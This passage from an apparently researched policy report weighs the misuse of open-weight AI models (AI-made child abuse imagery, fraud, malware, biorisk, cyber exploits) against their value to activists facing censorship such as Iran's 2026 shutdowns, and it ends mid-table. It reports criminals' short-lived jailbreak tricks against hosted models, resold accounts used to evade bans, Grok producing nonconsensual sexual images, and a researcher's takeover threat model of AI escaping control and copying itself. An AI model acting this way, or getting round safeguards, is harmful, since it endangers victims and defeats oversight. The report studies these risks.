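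According to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), analysts found 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the total includes the videos, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. The charity put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other abuse videos.

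IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that open-source models, which run on the offender's own machine and don't report anyone, "remain the tool of choice" for making child sexual abuse imagery. Members of dark web forums warn each other against hosted image generators because the company might keep records and identify them, and some forums ban people who try to use one. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 models that offenders had adapted to make this imagery, some of them to imitate particular children.

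Some of these children are survivors of earlier abuse. The charity describes a woman now in her twenties whose abuser circulated pictures of her as a small child. Offenders have since used those pictures to train a model that produces new ones. This kind of harm is at the top of the scale of evidence because the victim and the kind of tool are both known. It is also good evidence of marginal risk. These offenders avoid hosted models for the same reason a dissident would, so if hosted models were the only option, many of them would have to take a risk they now avoid.

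The offenders mainly use image and video generators, whereas an activist planning a protest or analysing documents needs a language model. Activists do use AI-made video, as the Venezuelan newsreaders showed, but limits on image generators would harm them much less than limits on language models. Image generators that have already been released cannot be recalled, so the remaining decisions concern newer and more capable ones. The IWF estimates that open models are several months behind commercial ones and expects offenders to benefit as the open models catch up.

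American figures are much larger and easier to misread. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of suspected child exploitation from technology companies and the public. It counted 4,700 reports connected with AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 figure roughly as follows.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
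|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no information that police could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users applying AI to an existing abuse file, with no written prompt | 145,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but unclear what | 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file and asking for abuse images | 30,000 |
| Abuse images that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-made abuse images | 7,000 |
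| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

Amazon had been scanning the data it collected for training models, some of it from the public web, and reporting known abuse images. Few people understood this at first. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, newspapers and even a Senate press release mistook an earlier batch of 380,000 Amazon reports for reports of new AI-made images.

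Only about half a percent of the 1.5 million reports clearly concern people who made or possessed such images. Including attempts to generate or alter them brings the total to around 180,000. Companies also appear to miss many AI-made images and videos. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 in reports filed between 2023 and 2025, while the companies had labelled only about 11,000. NCMEC also counts more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-made images in 2024 and 2025. In many cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

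Most of these reports describe what companies saw on their own services. NCMEC's statistics may therefore include an offender who uploads a photograph to a hosted model, but they will miss one who follows the forums' advice and works offline, unless the images surface elsewhere. Because the two organisations are looking at different groups of offenders, the larger American numbers are not evidence that hosted models cause most of the harm.

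### Fake nudes of classmates and other adults

Since 2025, British children who ask the IWF to help remove sexual images of themselves have been able to say they think the image is fake. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* gives 397 such reports for 2025 and 420 for the first half of 2026, so the rate has roughly doubled. These counts are based on the children's own suspicions and include images made with older kinds of editing. Many victims will never report anything, or won't know the image exists.

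The people who make fake sexual images of teenagers are often teenagers themselves, who want something quick and easy. Many use "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. In one Spanish case, 20 girls came forward as victims and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the pictures. In 2024, a wave of such images reached more than 200 schools, universities and military units in South Korea, and over 80% of the people arrested were teenagers.

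A nudify app is a dedicated service, though it may run on an open-weight image model. General-purpose hosted products can do the same harm if their developers allow it. In early 2026, according to Hughes and colleagues, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent.

There is no comparably good count for adults. The evidence suggests at most that this abuse depends on convenience, and a bully who can't find an easy app is less likely than a committed offender to learn how to run a model at home. Removing apps from app stores and search results should therefore help more with this problem than with the dark web forums.

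### Fraud

The FBI first counted AI-related crime separately in its 2025 figures. It recorded 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, out of nearly $21 billion lost to all online crime, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). AI featured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, out of $8.6 billion lost to all investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

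These are real victims, but the connection with AI is loose. In a statement to The Register, quoted by Shadow AI Watch, the FBI said it identifies AI cases from what complainants write and the keywords they use. A victim who never suspected that a chatbot wrote the messages won't mention it, so the true number could be much higher. But some complaints may mention AI only because the fraudster promised profits from an AI trading program.

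The published figures don't separate hosted models from open-weight ones. Most cases that investigators have described in detail involve hosted models, as in the Cambodian romance scam whose workers used ChatGPT. This is partly because hosted models leave records, and partly because fraudsters seldom need an unfiltered model.

Criminals' discussions suggest where AI helps them. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a discussion forum on Tor. It orders the communities by the stages of a typical fraud, from acquiring technical skills and stolen data to forging identities, attacking banks and laundering the money. AI had spread quickly through the communities where people exchange knowledge, but was nearly absent from those where they discuss forging documents, getting past banks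 and cashing out.

If those later steps are what limits a gang's income, better AI-written messages will add less to its profits than one might expect. But this evidence covers only what people discuss in public. The FBI lists forged identity documents among scammers' uses of AI, so some scammers have evidently found AI useful for forgery, even though the forum's forgers hardly mention using it.

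### Malware and the disappointing "Dark AI"

The best study of hackers' use of AI, by Hughes and colleagues, covers nearly 98,000 discussions about AI on cybercrime forums between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and December 2025. The team analysed about 3,200 of them closely, and one member read more than 20,000 others.

They found periods of great excitement about "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safeguards and sometimes as specially trained for crime. WormGPT is the best known. Many people asked for free access to these chatbots, but hardly anyone described achieving anything with them. Users complained that producing working code took expert help. One developer who left the market admitted that his much-publicised product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

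Lin and colleagues found a similarly small trade. Among 16,106 listings on three underground forums, they identified 32 that involved unfiltered models. Twenty advertised applications, and the other 12 mostly offered advice on building them.

Most forum users preferred ordinary commercial products. Experienced programmers used them to save time on routine code, often for legitimate jobs, while beginners still did better with ready-made hacking tools. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability or make malware significantly harder to detect. AI had made a difference in running fake social media accounts, manipulating search results and conducting some romance scams.

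The safeguards on hosted models seem to have caused users real difficulty. From late 2024, users complained that tricks for getting around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some switched to open-weight models, where a trick keeps working because the model never changes, but found them slower, worse and demanding to run. The activists who tried to fit a capable assistant on a laptop had similar problems.

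These findings have two limitations. Successful criminals have little incentive to explain their methods on a forum, and the study leaves out organised crime groups and government hackers. The models have also improved. By the middle of 2026, the most advanced hosted models could find vulnerabilities and were beginning to write code that exploits them, and the best open-weight models were only months behind. If the poor quality of open-weight models held criminals back in 2025, that obstacle is disappearing.

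### What companies see and what nobody sees

AI companies' reports contain the most detailed descriptions of misuse. OpenAI's investigators could read the conversations of the scammers they banned, so they knew what the scammers had asked for, what the model had supplied and, in some cases, what happened next. No comparable reports exist for models run on private computers.

Such reports describe selected cases and don't give a rate of misuse. A rise in reported cases may not mean a rise in crime. MediaPost repeats an estimate that OpenAI reported child exploitation to NCMEC about 80 times as often in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier. More offenders may have tried to use its services, but the company also had more users and may have become better at catching offenders or more willing to report them.

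A made-up example shows how badly the records could mislead. Suppose that 1,000 criminals use hosted models and another 1,000 use local ones. The companies catch 10% of the first group, and the police happen to find the model on the computers of 1% of the second. The public record would then contain 100 cases involving hosted models and 10 involving local ones. If 500 criminals then switched from hosted models to local ones, the record would contain 50 hosted cases and 15 local ones. Recorded misuse would fall by about 40% even though crime had not fallen.

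Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in resold accounts for the main chatbots, along with requests for help getting around bans. This suggests that, at least until the end of 2025, many people who lost access to a hosted model wanted it back and didn't consider a local one a good substitute. But the trade doesn't show how many criminals have switched to local models, because anyone satisfied with one would have no reason to buy an account.

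Activists' use of these models is also hard to measure. The Human Rights Foundation knows what its trainees tell it, and much of what they have built so far relied on hosted models. Someone in Minsk who downloads a model and quietly uses it to organise a strike fund doesn't appear in anyone's figures. Crime is somewhat easier to count because fraud and abuse have victims, some of whom go to the police, while successful private organising may leave no trace. The people who publicise examples of either use tend to have an interest in the matter, whether they sell security services or train activists.

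Police could close part of the gap by recording which AI models they find on computers seized in fraud and child abuse cases, and publishing the totals. IWF notes that AI-made images sometimes carry hidden data that identifies the model, although offenders can remove it. Nobody should compile a similar record of activists, because it would help the governments they are hiding from. An anonymous survey of people in exile would be safer, since they could describe which models they used before they left, and for what, without identifying anyone still in the country.

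## How does the risk of rare, very large harm change the comparison?

The record of Tor and VPNs contains no case of one user killing thousands of people. Even the worst offenders on Tor each harm a limited number of people, so total harm rises roughly in step with the number of offenders. That would no longer hold if an AI model were good enough to help someone start a pandemic. One user could then do more harm than all the others combined, and decades of data on ordinary crime would be almost useless for predicting it.

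### How a tiny probability can outweigh everything else

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million. If publishing a model's weights adds a small chance each year of another pandemic that deadly, multiplying that chance by the toll gives the average number of extra deaths a year.

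| Added chance per year | Average extra deaths per year | Chance of ten years without the extra pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300 | 99.99% |

Suppose the same release gave activists a benefit worth 1,000 lives a year, counting each prison sentence avoided as part of a life. That is far more than anyone has documented. This benefit would outweigh the risk if the added chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, but not if it were 1 in 10,000. We can't learn from experience which figure is right, because in either case ten years will almost certainly pass without a disaster.

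People therefore have to estimate the risk from its parts. If ten groups a year tried to start a pandemic, and the model gave each an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the added risk would be 1 in 1,000 a year. If only one group tried each decade, it would be 1 in 100,000. Nobody has a good count of such groups, though they have existed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make a biological weapon in 1993. According to *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on open-weight models and biosecurity, the cult had money and motivation but lacked expertise, which a model might supply.

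Greenblatt guesses that releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, rather than having companies host them behind good safeguards, adds somewhat more than 1 in 1,000 a year to the risk. He expects about 100,000 deaths a year as a result, though he is very uncertain. The table lists only 30,000 for a 1 in 1,000 chance, so much of his total must come from the chance that a pandemic is worse or that one attack inspires others.

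A reader objected that terrorists already have cheap ways to kill many people and rarely use them. Greenblatt agrees that this lowers the risk, but thinks we can't rule out a few slightly competent attempts, and his estimate assumes no more than that. This possibility is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't establish whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20,000. If critics could choose the probability, the same calculation would make a public library look too dangerous to keep open, so it matters a great deal whether models actually help attackers.

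### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. The models ran without the companies' safety filters, so they were closer to unfiltered models than the versions sold to the public are.

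Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

This null result is weaker than it sounds, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group tended to get further through the steps and did better on four of the five tasks, though none of those four differences was statistically significant in the full sample. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly lowered people's chances or more than doubled them.

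The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and someone more skilled might get more help from it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The models in the trial are also out of date, and anyone can now download one that is about as capable overall, or more so. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6 on an index of general ability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Two of the strongest models the novices had, o3 and GPT-5, score 147.3 and 150.0. The index doesn't measure laboratory skill.

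### Why Anthropic's ratings sound more alarming

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two levels of chemical and biological risk. A model at the first level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a model at the second, CB-2, could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 (June), Opus 5 (July) and Mythos 5.1 (September) reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June, it said that the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models, and that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

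In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which experts worked with the model. In the biology scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

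The age of the models explains only part of the difference between these ratings and the trial. Participants in the trial could use Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic had already said it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help someone with a basic technical background. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53-fold on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. Hong and colleagues note that most earlier studies tested written plans or information searches. A good plan is much easier to produce than a successful experiment, which probably explains much of the gap. Even so, a 2.53-fold improvement is just inside the range of effects that the trial couldn't exclude.

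Anthropic also has to choose precautions before anyone knows what the most capable attacker could do, whereas the trial measured how much AI helped a typical novice. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that open-weight models are dangerous, but a high rating also commits it to filters that inconvenience paying customers. The evidence suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help at most, and that newer ones probably give more. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much more they help.

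### How soon do open-weight models catch up?

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months since January. Other measurements give a longer lag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, and found it as capable overall as a hosted model from December 2025, six months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

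The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may be more reliable.

Half a year is a reasonable estimate of the lag, though none of these studies measured it for biology. If biology follows the same pattern, an open-weight equivalent of June's Mythos 5 should appear between late 2026 and the spring of 2027. Models at CB-1 may already be available for download, since Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model from May 2025 had reached that level. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

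The lag gives defenders half a year to prepare, which is little time for a biological threat. Greenblatt thinks most of the risk at this level would disappear if companies that make DNA to order properly checked their orders and customers. A government that starts drafting a rule requiring these checks when a dangerous hosted model appears will probably still be drafting it when the open-weight version arrives.

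### Serious cyberattacks

Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier is better measured for hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the newest version.

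One of AISI's tests is a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. GLM-5.2 got as far as a hosted model released less than seven months earlier, at an estimated $46 per attempt compared with about $85 for the hosted model. Nobody was defending the network, so a well-protected real one would be harder.

Two hosted models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. On CAISI's test of building exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software, Mythos Preview scored 57 and GLM-5.2 scored 21. If the lag AISI reported held, open-weight models would have matched the April models between August and November, though AISI cautions that its results don't predict this.

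Open-weight models are already good enough to cause harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users could not yet install them. Developers of such software now have a strong reason to deliver fixes faster.

Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's agents broke into them. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change tactics in a week. Both points are plausible, and which matters more probably depends on who is under attack. Large technology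 companies can adopt new defences quickly, but hospitals and water companies often run old software.

Cyberattacks could kill many people by shutting down hospitals or power grids, but they happen constantly and vary widely in size. Governments are therefore likely to see the damage growing before the worst attack, whereas a pandemic may come without any smaller events to warn them.

Precautions against the two risks would also affect activists differently. An activist examining spyware on her phone needs some of the same skills as a hacker, so a model with no knowledge of hacking would be less useful to her. She doesn't need virology, so she would barely notice if dangerous virology were removed from the model's training data. Greenblatt suggests that removing it might cut the biological risk to a half or a third.

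### When does Greenblatt think release becomes a mistake?

Greenblatt thinks publishing model weights probably reduces the risk of AI takeover by enough to outweigh his estimated 100,000 deaths a year, so he doesn't conclude that developers should keep such models closed. In a takeover, powerful AI systems escape human control and may kill most people. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%. In his view, publishing weights probably lowers that risk by letting outside researchers study and alter models, and by helping the public understand what AI can do.

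If a takeover killed half of humanity, lowering its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would save roughly four million lives on average, or 40 years of deaths at Greenblatt's rate of about 100,000 a year. He still calls release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain and doesn't campaign for it. But he thinks people mainly worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against it either.

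This calculation doesn't include benefits to activists. Greenblatt thinks release at this level would be harmful overall if it did nothing to reduce later risks. Anyone who accepts his estimate of deaths but not his views on takeover would need other benefits worth 100,000 lives a year to justify release, and the evidence on activists shows benefits nowhere near that large.

The research benefit is also disputed. One reader said that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with smaller ones. If so, developers could hold back only the largest models and preserve most of the benefit. Greenblatt replied that researchers do use fairly large models and will probably use larger ones, but he agreed that the benefit is uncertain. He also accepts that it would shrink if companies gave researchers better access to hosted models.

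Greenblatt thinks release will probably become a mistake once models can do either of the following:

- speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast;
- copy themselves and survive without human help.

He is less certain about models that can significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons, a capability close to Anthropic's CB-2, but thinks releasing them would probably be bad too.

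The first condition may be close to being met. Mowshowitz cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing. If they do, and open-weight models stay about half a year behind, Greenblatt's own argument would become a reason not to release the most capable ones during 2027.

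### What can one developer's restraint achieve?

Developers often argue that holding back a model is pointless if a rival will publish a similar one. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes a case from 2025. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to do harm, tested it, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

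How much a developer can reduce this risk by withholding a model depends on whether rivals already offer an equally capable one. Suppose releasing a model would add a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a pandemic like COVID-19. Withholding it would prevent about 15,000 deaths on average if a rival released an equally capable model six months later, but almost none if the rival's model were already out. The developer with the most capable open-weight model therefore has much more influence over the risk than those behind it. In June 2026 the leader was probably China's Z.ai, so restraint by an American company with a weaker model would have achieved little.

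The same reasoning reduces the benefit of release. If a rival's model is about to appear anyway, activists can use that one, so they lose only a few months if the first developer waits.

### Why waiting can be worth its cost

A company can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did under US export controls in June, or block a dangerous user, but nobody can do either once a model's weights are published. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped people from using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

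Because release is permanent, it can be better to wait even when releasing now looks worthwhile on average. Suppose a model would bring 10 units of benefit a year for five years, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous and would also do 80 units of harm a year. Releasing it now is worth 50 units of benefit minus 40 of expected harm, or 10. Suppose also that a year of testing would reveal whether it is dangerous. Waiting, and releasing it only if it is safe, gives a 90% chance of four years of benefit, which is worth 36 units on average.

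The result changes if the chance of danger is only 1%: releasing now is worth 46 and waiting a little under 40. In this example, waiting is better only if the chance of danger is above about 3%. The developer also has to learn something during the wait. A year in which nobody runs a new trial or improves the checks on DNA orders would delay the benefits for very little gain.

These numbers usually overstate what the activist in Gladstein's example would lose, because she can keep using every model that developers have already published. She would lose more by waiting if the new model were small enough to run at home, or if it were the first good one to answer political questions honestly in her language. Neither of those qualities makes a model more useful for building a weapon.

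## How do restrictive states respond, and what do they gain from the same AI?

An activist can keep using a published model only if she can get a copy and the police don't find it on her laptop. Governments have spent two decades learning to fight VPNs and Tor, and much of what they learned applies to AI. Several also use AI to watch the people it might help.

### Blocking, probing and pressure

The mildest measure is to block the addresses of known servers, as China did to Tor's public relays in September 2009. This is easy, but it can also block businesses the country needs if they share addresses with the tool. When Russia tried to block Telegram in April 2018, the app moved onto Amazon's and Google's cloud servers, and the censors blocked millions of those companies' addresses. Unrelated shops and games stopped working, while most users could still open Telegram, and Russia gave up two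 years later.

To find servers whose addresses aren't public, censors inspect traffic for signs of a circumvention tool, such as the size, timing and first few bytes of a connection. They can then connect to the suspected server, posing as a user, and block it if it responds like a proxy. China was probing Tor's bridges this way by 2011. In November 2021 it also began blocking some connections because they looked too random to be ordinary web traffic.

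False alarms make circumvention tools harder to detect. Suppose one connection in 1,000 uses such a tool, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 connections, it would flag 90 of the 100 that use the tool and 999 that don't, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Censors can rule out many of these by probing the suspected servers. The blogger kaiyanfan argues in *GFW Technical Review 14* that China's censors must still be cautious, because the public notices their errors, while a developer whose experiment fails can quietly try again. Developers lose this advantage when a government stops caring how many innocent connections it breaks.

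Persistent blocking can shrink even a popular tool's user base. Lantern's monthly users in China fell from more than 4 million to fewer than half a million. Some of those people probably moved to other tools, so the drop is better evidence of what censors can do to one product than of what they can do to circumvention as a whole.

Governments also pressure the companies that distribute these tools. Apple removed VPN apps from its Chinese App Store in July 2017 and from its Russian one in July 2024, both times to comply with the authorities. Unlike Android users, most iPhone users can't install apps from outside the App Store.

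In 2018, developers of anti-censorship tools lost one of their best techniques, domain fronting, when foreign cloud companies stopped allowing it. Domain fronting made a connection appear to go to a harmless address on a big cloud service, such as one of Google's, while the real destination was encrypted so that only the cloud company could read it and forward the request. To stop a tool that used it, a censor had to block the whole cloud service. Google ended the practice in April 2018 and Amazon soon followed, in the same weeks that Russia was blocking their addresses while trying to block Telegram. Russian pressure may not have been the cause, since Google said it had never officially supported domain fronting and had long planned the change. Either way, the tools had depended on companies that had never promised to keep allowing the technique.

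Restrictive states may completely block companies that refuse to cooperate. Circumvention Corpus, a collection of research summaries, describes how Iran ordered Telegram, Instagram and WhatsApp to remove content or be blocked entirely, and sped up its blocking when foreign platforms refused during the 2022 protests. AI companies could face the same choice.

Domestic substitutes make blocking less disruptive. Since September 2025, Russia has required sellers to install Max, a state-backed messaging app, on new phones. Iran spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, which keeps domestic banking, shopping and messaging working without the foreign internet. These services reduce demand for VPNs and make it easier for the government to cut the foreign connection.

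Most states punish only some of the people who get around the blocks. In 2023, police in the Chinese city of Chengde confiscated about a million yuan that a programmer had earned by working for a foreign company through a VPN. Millions of others in China did much the same without being punished. Selective punishment takes little effort, and since nobody knows who will be next, it can frighten many more people than it punishes. It also lets the police charge someone they already dislike with using a VPN.

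### Iran's shutdowns in 2026

The harshest response is to cut the network. Iran did so twice in five months, and by the second shutdown it had learned how to exempt the people it wanted online.

Protests began in Iran on 28 December 2025. At first the authorities slowed connections and cut them in particular places. Filterwatch, which monitors Iranian internet policy, reports that on 8 January 2026, as the protests grew, Iran withdrew 98.5% of its IPv6 addresses several hours before the main shutdown. IPv6 is the newer of the internet's two addressing systems, and Filterwatch thinks the aim was to push traffic onto the older one, which Iran's equipment can inspect more easily.

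That evening the authorities cut international traffic, the domestic National Information Network, mobile phones and even landlines. Responses to outside probes of Iranian networks fell to about 3%. Shutting down the domestic network meant giving up the services the government had built to make isolation bearable.

The authorities couldn't keep this up for long. Text messages came back on 15 and 16 January, followed by selected newsrooms and businesses, then domestic apps. Google Search returned around 17 January, but most of the foreign internet remained unreachable. The authorities had moved from a blacklist, which blocks only what the censor has banned, to a whitelist, which allows only what the censor has approved. Broader access returned on 27 January, but traffic in mid-February was still only 59% of its earlier level.

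The second shutdown began on 28 February, after American and Israeli airstrikes, and lasted about 88 days. This time the state made much more use of a tiered internet, in which only approved people have open access. Some had "white SIM" cards, which give a phone an unfiltered connection, and others had "Internet Pro", a paid service for approved customers. In March, a government spokesperson said openly that access was going to people "who can better deliver the message".

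ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* followed 97 paid accounts on X that the platform listed as based in Iran. ASL19 develops and distributes circumvention tools for Iranians. During the January blackout, 64 of the accounts posted 1,368 times, or about twice a day each. Between 28 February and 23 April, 90 of them posted 40,591 times, or about eight times a day each. The later group also included more members of parliament, military channels and obscure government supporters.

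Filterwatch reports that the authorities also cut off privileged SIM cards on 8 January, which seems to conflict with ASL19's findings. Both may be right if the cards failed only at first or some of the accounts had another connection. The low rate of posting in January is consistent with the approved tier of access barely working. ASL19 chose its accounts from a website used to find people who stay online during shutdowns, so we can't use its sample to estimate how many Iranians had this access.

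Ordinary users had very little access left. Daily users of Psiphon, a free circumvention tool, fell from as many as 6 million in Iran to under 100,000. A VPN can't help when there is no foreign connection or when the network allows connections only to approved destinations.

Starlink connects through satellites, so it avoids Iran's cables. In January, volunteers inside the country used Starlink terminals to get thousands of people online, and a messaging app that ran over domestic networks served at least hundreds of thousands. But someone has to smuggle in each terminal, and its dish needs a view of the sky. Iran had outlawed Starlink in 2025, and police arrested people for having or selling the equipment. Thousands of connections are enough to get videos of a massacre out of the country, but they can't replace the internet for tens of millions of people.

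The main limit on the shutdowns was their cost. Filterwatch cites an estimate of 5 trillion tomans a day in January, roughly $35 million at the exchange rate then. At that rate, losses over 88 days would total 440 trillion tomans. In a national survey the government published in May, 47.5% of respondents reported damage to businesses or income, and 78% called access to the internet unfair. Only 8.2% wanted to keep the restrictions as they were.

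On 25 May, a special committee voted nine to two to restore access. Opponents went to court, and a judge suspended the committee, but the restoration went ahead. So the cost of cutting access did matter, though it took almost three months to change the policy.

The internet that came back was also worse. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) reports that some monitors put network capacity at 86% of its level before the cut, while international traffic had recovered to only about 60% of its level before January. Many more devices were connected, but each carried less data than ever recorded, because the authorities were slowing and disrupting connections. Counting connected devices would miss much of this censorship. Some customers were still receiving advertisements for Internet Pro, and Filterwatch expects the service to be ready for the next shutdown.

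A tiered internet weakens the protection that activists get from using the same tools as film fans and office workers. If exporters, journalists and programmers can apply for an approved connection, the government can cut off everyone else with less disruption. Approved users also risk losing their own access if they share it.

### Russia's shorter cuts

Russia has mostly cut mobile internet region by region, for hours or days at a time, and left home connections running. In March 2026, the cuts reached central Moscow. Officials usually say the cuts protect against Ukrainian drones, which can navigate using mobile networks. That is credible for some of the cuts, since drones do strike Russian cities, but the authorities also gain practice in running a whitelist, a list of approved services that phones can still open during a cut. It includes state websites, Russian social networks and the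 messaging app Max. VPNs don't work during a cut because their servers aren't on the list.

Russia's laws make VPNs harder to use but don't make using one a crime. Promoting them has been illegal since March 2024. Since September 2025, people can also be fined for deliberately searching for "extremist" material, and courts can treat VPN use as an aggravating circumstance in another crime. Some Russian websites now block visitors who are using a VPN.

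This restraint is probably deliberate, since a ban on all VPN use would make tens of millions of people offenders. But if the focus groups described earlier are a good guide, criminal punishment would make many of them stop using VPNs, so the government has not yet used its strongest measure.

### A language model that searches for gaps

AI has begun to speed up the contest between censors and the researchers trying to get around their blocks. When a censor changes its methods, researchers often need weeks or months to work out what triggers the new block and design a way around it. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst presented CircumVolve, which uses a language model for much of this trial and error. According to UMass Amherst's *Researchers Use AI to Outsmart Nation-State Internet Censorship*, doctoral students Ali Zohaib and Jade Sheffey developed it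 under Amir Houmansadr, one of the researchers who described the contest as an arms race in 2012.

The model writes a short program that changes how a connection appears to the network. The system tests the program, scores it and returns the results to the model, which writes new versions of the best attempts. A program scores well only if it gets past the censor and the website still answers properly. Without the second condition, the model could score well by removing the name of the blocked site.

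In *CircumVolve, a study using large language models* (2026), researchers tested programs against a simulated censor, where they could see why a program worked, and from rented servers in China, Iran, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. They found 47 methods for evading censorship across five of the internet's basic protocols, 27 of them new as far as they know. In every country, at least one method worked for each protocol they tested. In successful runs, using the model typically cost less than a dollar before the first success.

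A method that worked in one country often failed in another, because it exploited a mistake in particular equipment. Two censors may block the same site but read the traffic differently. For one newer protocol, China's equipment lets the offending message through and drops what follows, while equipment in Pakistan and Kazakhstan drops the message itself. Both countries buy censorship technology from China, so a shared supplier doesn't guarantee shared weaknesses. The researchers had not expected any method to work everywhere.

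A tool developer needs to find only one unusual case that censors handle incorrectly, so cheap, automated search should favour the developer, at least for a while. But the researchers published their code and methods, and a government could run the same search to find the gaps first. They argue that well-resourced censors could discover these methods anyway, and that censors tend to take months to update their systems. If that is right, activists benefit only when developers get the methods to users through app updates before censors respond.

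The tests also covered only part of the censorship in Iran. The researchers finished their Iranian experiments before the shutdown of 28 February, and they looked for ways past filters that check traffic against rules. Those methods cannot get a message through a connection that the state has switched off. Rented servers may also face different filtering from a phone or home connection.

CircumVolve is an example of how AI can help people under censorship who never use a model themselves. Its experiments all used GPT-5.1, a hosted model, and the researchers were in Massachusetts. Much of AI's benefit for internet freedom may come from work like this, which needs neither open weights nor an unfiltered model.

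### Which measures would work against AI?

States can use the same measures against AI, but how well these measures work depends on whether a person is using a hosted chatbot, trying to download a model or running one she already has.

| Measure | Against a hosted chatbot | Against a download | Against a model already on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
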